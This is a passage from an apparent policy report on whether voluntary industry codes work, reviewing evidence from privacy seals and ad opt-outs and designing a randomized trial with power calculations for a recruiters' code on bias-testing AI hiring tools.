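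The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If about half of the professionals would normally choose a given option, a study of this size could reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

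News stories may have made more difference. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid cars' true emissions during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have built such software, while some of the others would. But students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

The experiment does not closely match an association code for deployers. Participants read the code once, in a hypothetical job where nobody would check what they did. The result is a reason to doubt that publishing a code is enough, but the experiment didn't test a code that comes with training or inspections.

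### Privacy seals and opt-outs

Older studies of the internet show how outsiders can check a voluntary scheme without relying on its members. Edelman automatically tested whether websites sent junk email or offered unwanted software, and found that those with TRUSTe's privacy seal were less trustworthy than others. He also traced the seal's membership over time. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, none of which later failed the tests. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and 3.4% failed. He rated every site on its recent behaviour, so the increase reflects which sites joined, not whether members got worse.

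TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Even if this is true, it doesn't contradict the finding. A site that sent 500 junk emails a week could cut this to 300 to earn the seal and still be worse than most sites without one. The seal would then have improved the site's behaviour but still misled anyone who trusted it.

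Edelman's tests also measured some things that the seal did not cover. TRUSTe set no limit on how many emails a site could send and had no rule about the software it offered. Some members may have followed every rule and still failed. Edelman argues that users care about these behaviours whatever the rules say, which is reasonable for judging a seal but less so for judging whether members keep their promises. (He also sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the tests.)

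The Network Advertising Initiative's code required online advertisers to let people opt out of targeted advertising. In the 2011 study *Tracking the Trackers*, Mayer opted out of 64 members' targeted advertising and found that 33 left tracking cookies on his computer. Most were not clearly breaking the code, because it required them to stop targeting advertisements but did not require them to stop tracking. But at least eight had promised in their own privacy policies to stop tracking too.

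*AdChoices?*, by Komanduri, Shay and colleagues, examined industry association members' privacy policies and the advertisements on 100 leading websites. Most members met some of the requirements, but many targeted advertisements lacked the required label and link.

Neither study compared members with similar non-members, so they measured compliance but not the code's effect. They show that a widely adopted code can leave a gap between what users expect and what members must do. A recruiters' code that promised "human review" without defining it could leave the same gap. Compliance would also be harder to check, because anyone can inspect cookies on their own computer but an applicant can't see how a recruiter's tool ranked them.

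### A study an association could run

An association could test whether its code works by randomly choosing which members join first, as Boudreau did with factories in Bangladesh. This suits an association because every member can eventually join, and the association can present the delay as a way to introduce the code in manageable stages.

Suppose a recruiters' association writes a code that requires members to test AI tools for bias before using them. It enrolls members that plan to introduce a tool in the coming year, then randomly assigns half to join the code immediately and half to join a year later. At the end of the year, before the second group joins, outside assessors check whether each member tested its new tool before using it. Because the order is random, selection can't easily explain a difference between the groups.

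The number of members needed depends on how large an effect the association wants to be able to detect. If *p*₁ is the share that test without the code, *p*₂ the share that test with it and *p* the average of the two, each group needs about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

members. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting an effect when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. For a rise from 20% to 35%, the formula gives 138 members in each group, or 276 in total.

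| Rise in the share that test before use | Members needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 1,094 |
| 20% to 30% | 294 |
| 20% to 35% | 138 |
| 20% to 50% | 39 |

The 20% starting point is a guess, since nobody knows how many recruiters test their tools before use. Many associations would also be too small to run this study alone. The Dutch foundation tested 37 insurers in 2023. If it split them into two groups, it could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if the rate reached at least about 65%. A small association that found no significant effect would therefore have learned very little. Several associations with similar codes could run the study together.

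### What could go wrong

Members of the second group might copy the first. Recruiters meet at conferences and hire each other's staff, and the code would probably be public. If copying raised testing in the second group from 20% to 25%, the difference between the groups would shrink from 15 percentage points to 10, and the study would need 329 members in each group instead of 138. With only 138, it could easily miss the effect of a code that had changed behavior in both groups.

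The association could reduce copying by assigning whole regional branches instead of individual members. But members of the same branch tend to behave alike, so each one adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of members in a branch and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With ten members per branch and an *r* of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and each group needs about 200 members.

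Self-reporting would be a more serious problem, because random assignment doesn't remove the bias it introduces. A member that has just signed a code has more reason to say it tests its tools than a member that hasn't. Suppose 20% of each group test their tools, and 15% of the non-testers among the signers claim to. The signers' reported rate would be 32%, and the association would see a 12-point improvement even though no member had changed its behavior.

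Outsiders therefore need to do the measuring. They could ask for the dated results of each test and compare the date with when the tool went into use. They should not know which group a member is in or be paid by the member. They would also need a minimum standard for what counts as a test, such as requiring that it use the member's own applicants. Otherwise, a member could pass by submitting the vendor's brochure.

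If members know that assessors will visit, some in both groups will test their tools for that reason alone, and the code will appear to have less effect than it would under normal conditions. To reduce this problem, the association could tell members at the start that it might check records, without saying when or which ones.

Members may also drop out or hide tools. Suppose the code has no effect on testing, and 28 of the 138 members in the first group test their tools. If 30 members that don't test resign when they see what the code requires, the testing rate rises from 20% to 26% (28 of 108). To avoid this, the researchers should count every member in its original group, even if it resigns. They should also list each member's planned tools before assigning the groups, so that a member can't later claim it had nothing to test. They should separately count members that cancel a purchase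 because of the code, like the New York employer that avoided such tools for jobs in the city.

A year is also too short to show whether the effect lasts, and no comparison group remains once the second group enters. The study could not show whether legislators postponed a law because of the code.

Finally, an association that has promoted its code may not want to publish a disappointing result. It could commit itself to disclosure by publishing the study's design in advance and, as the Alliance did with Boudreau, letting independent researchers report whatever they find.
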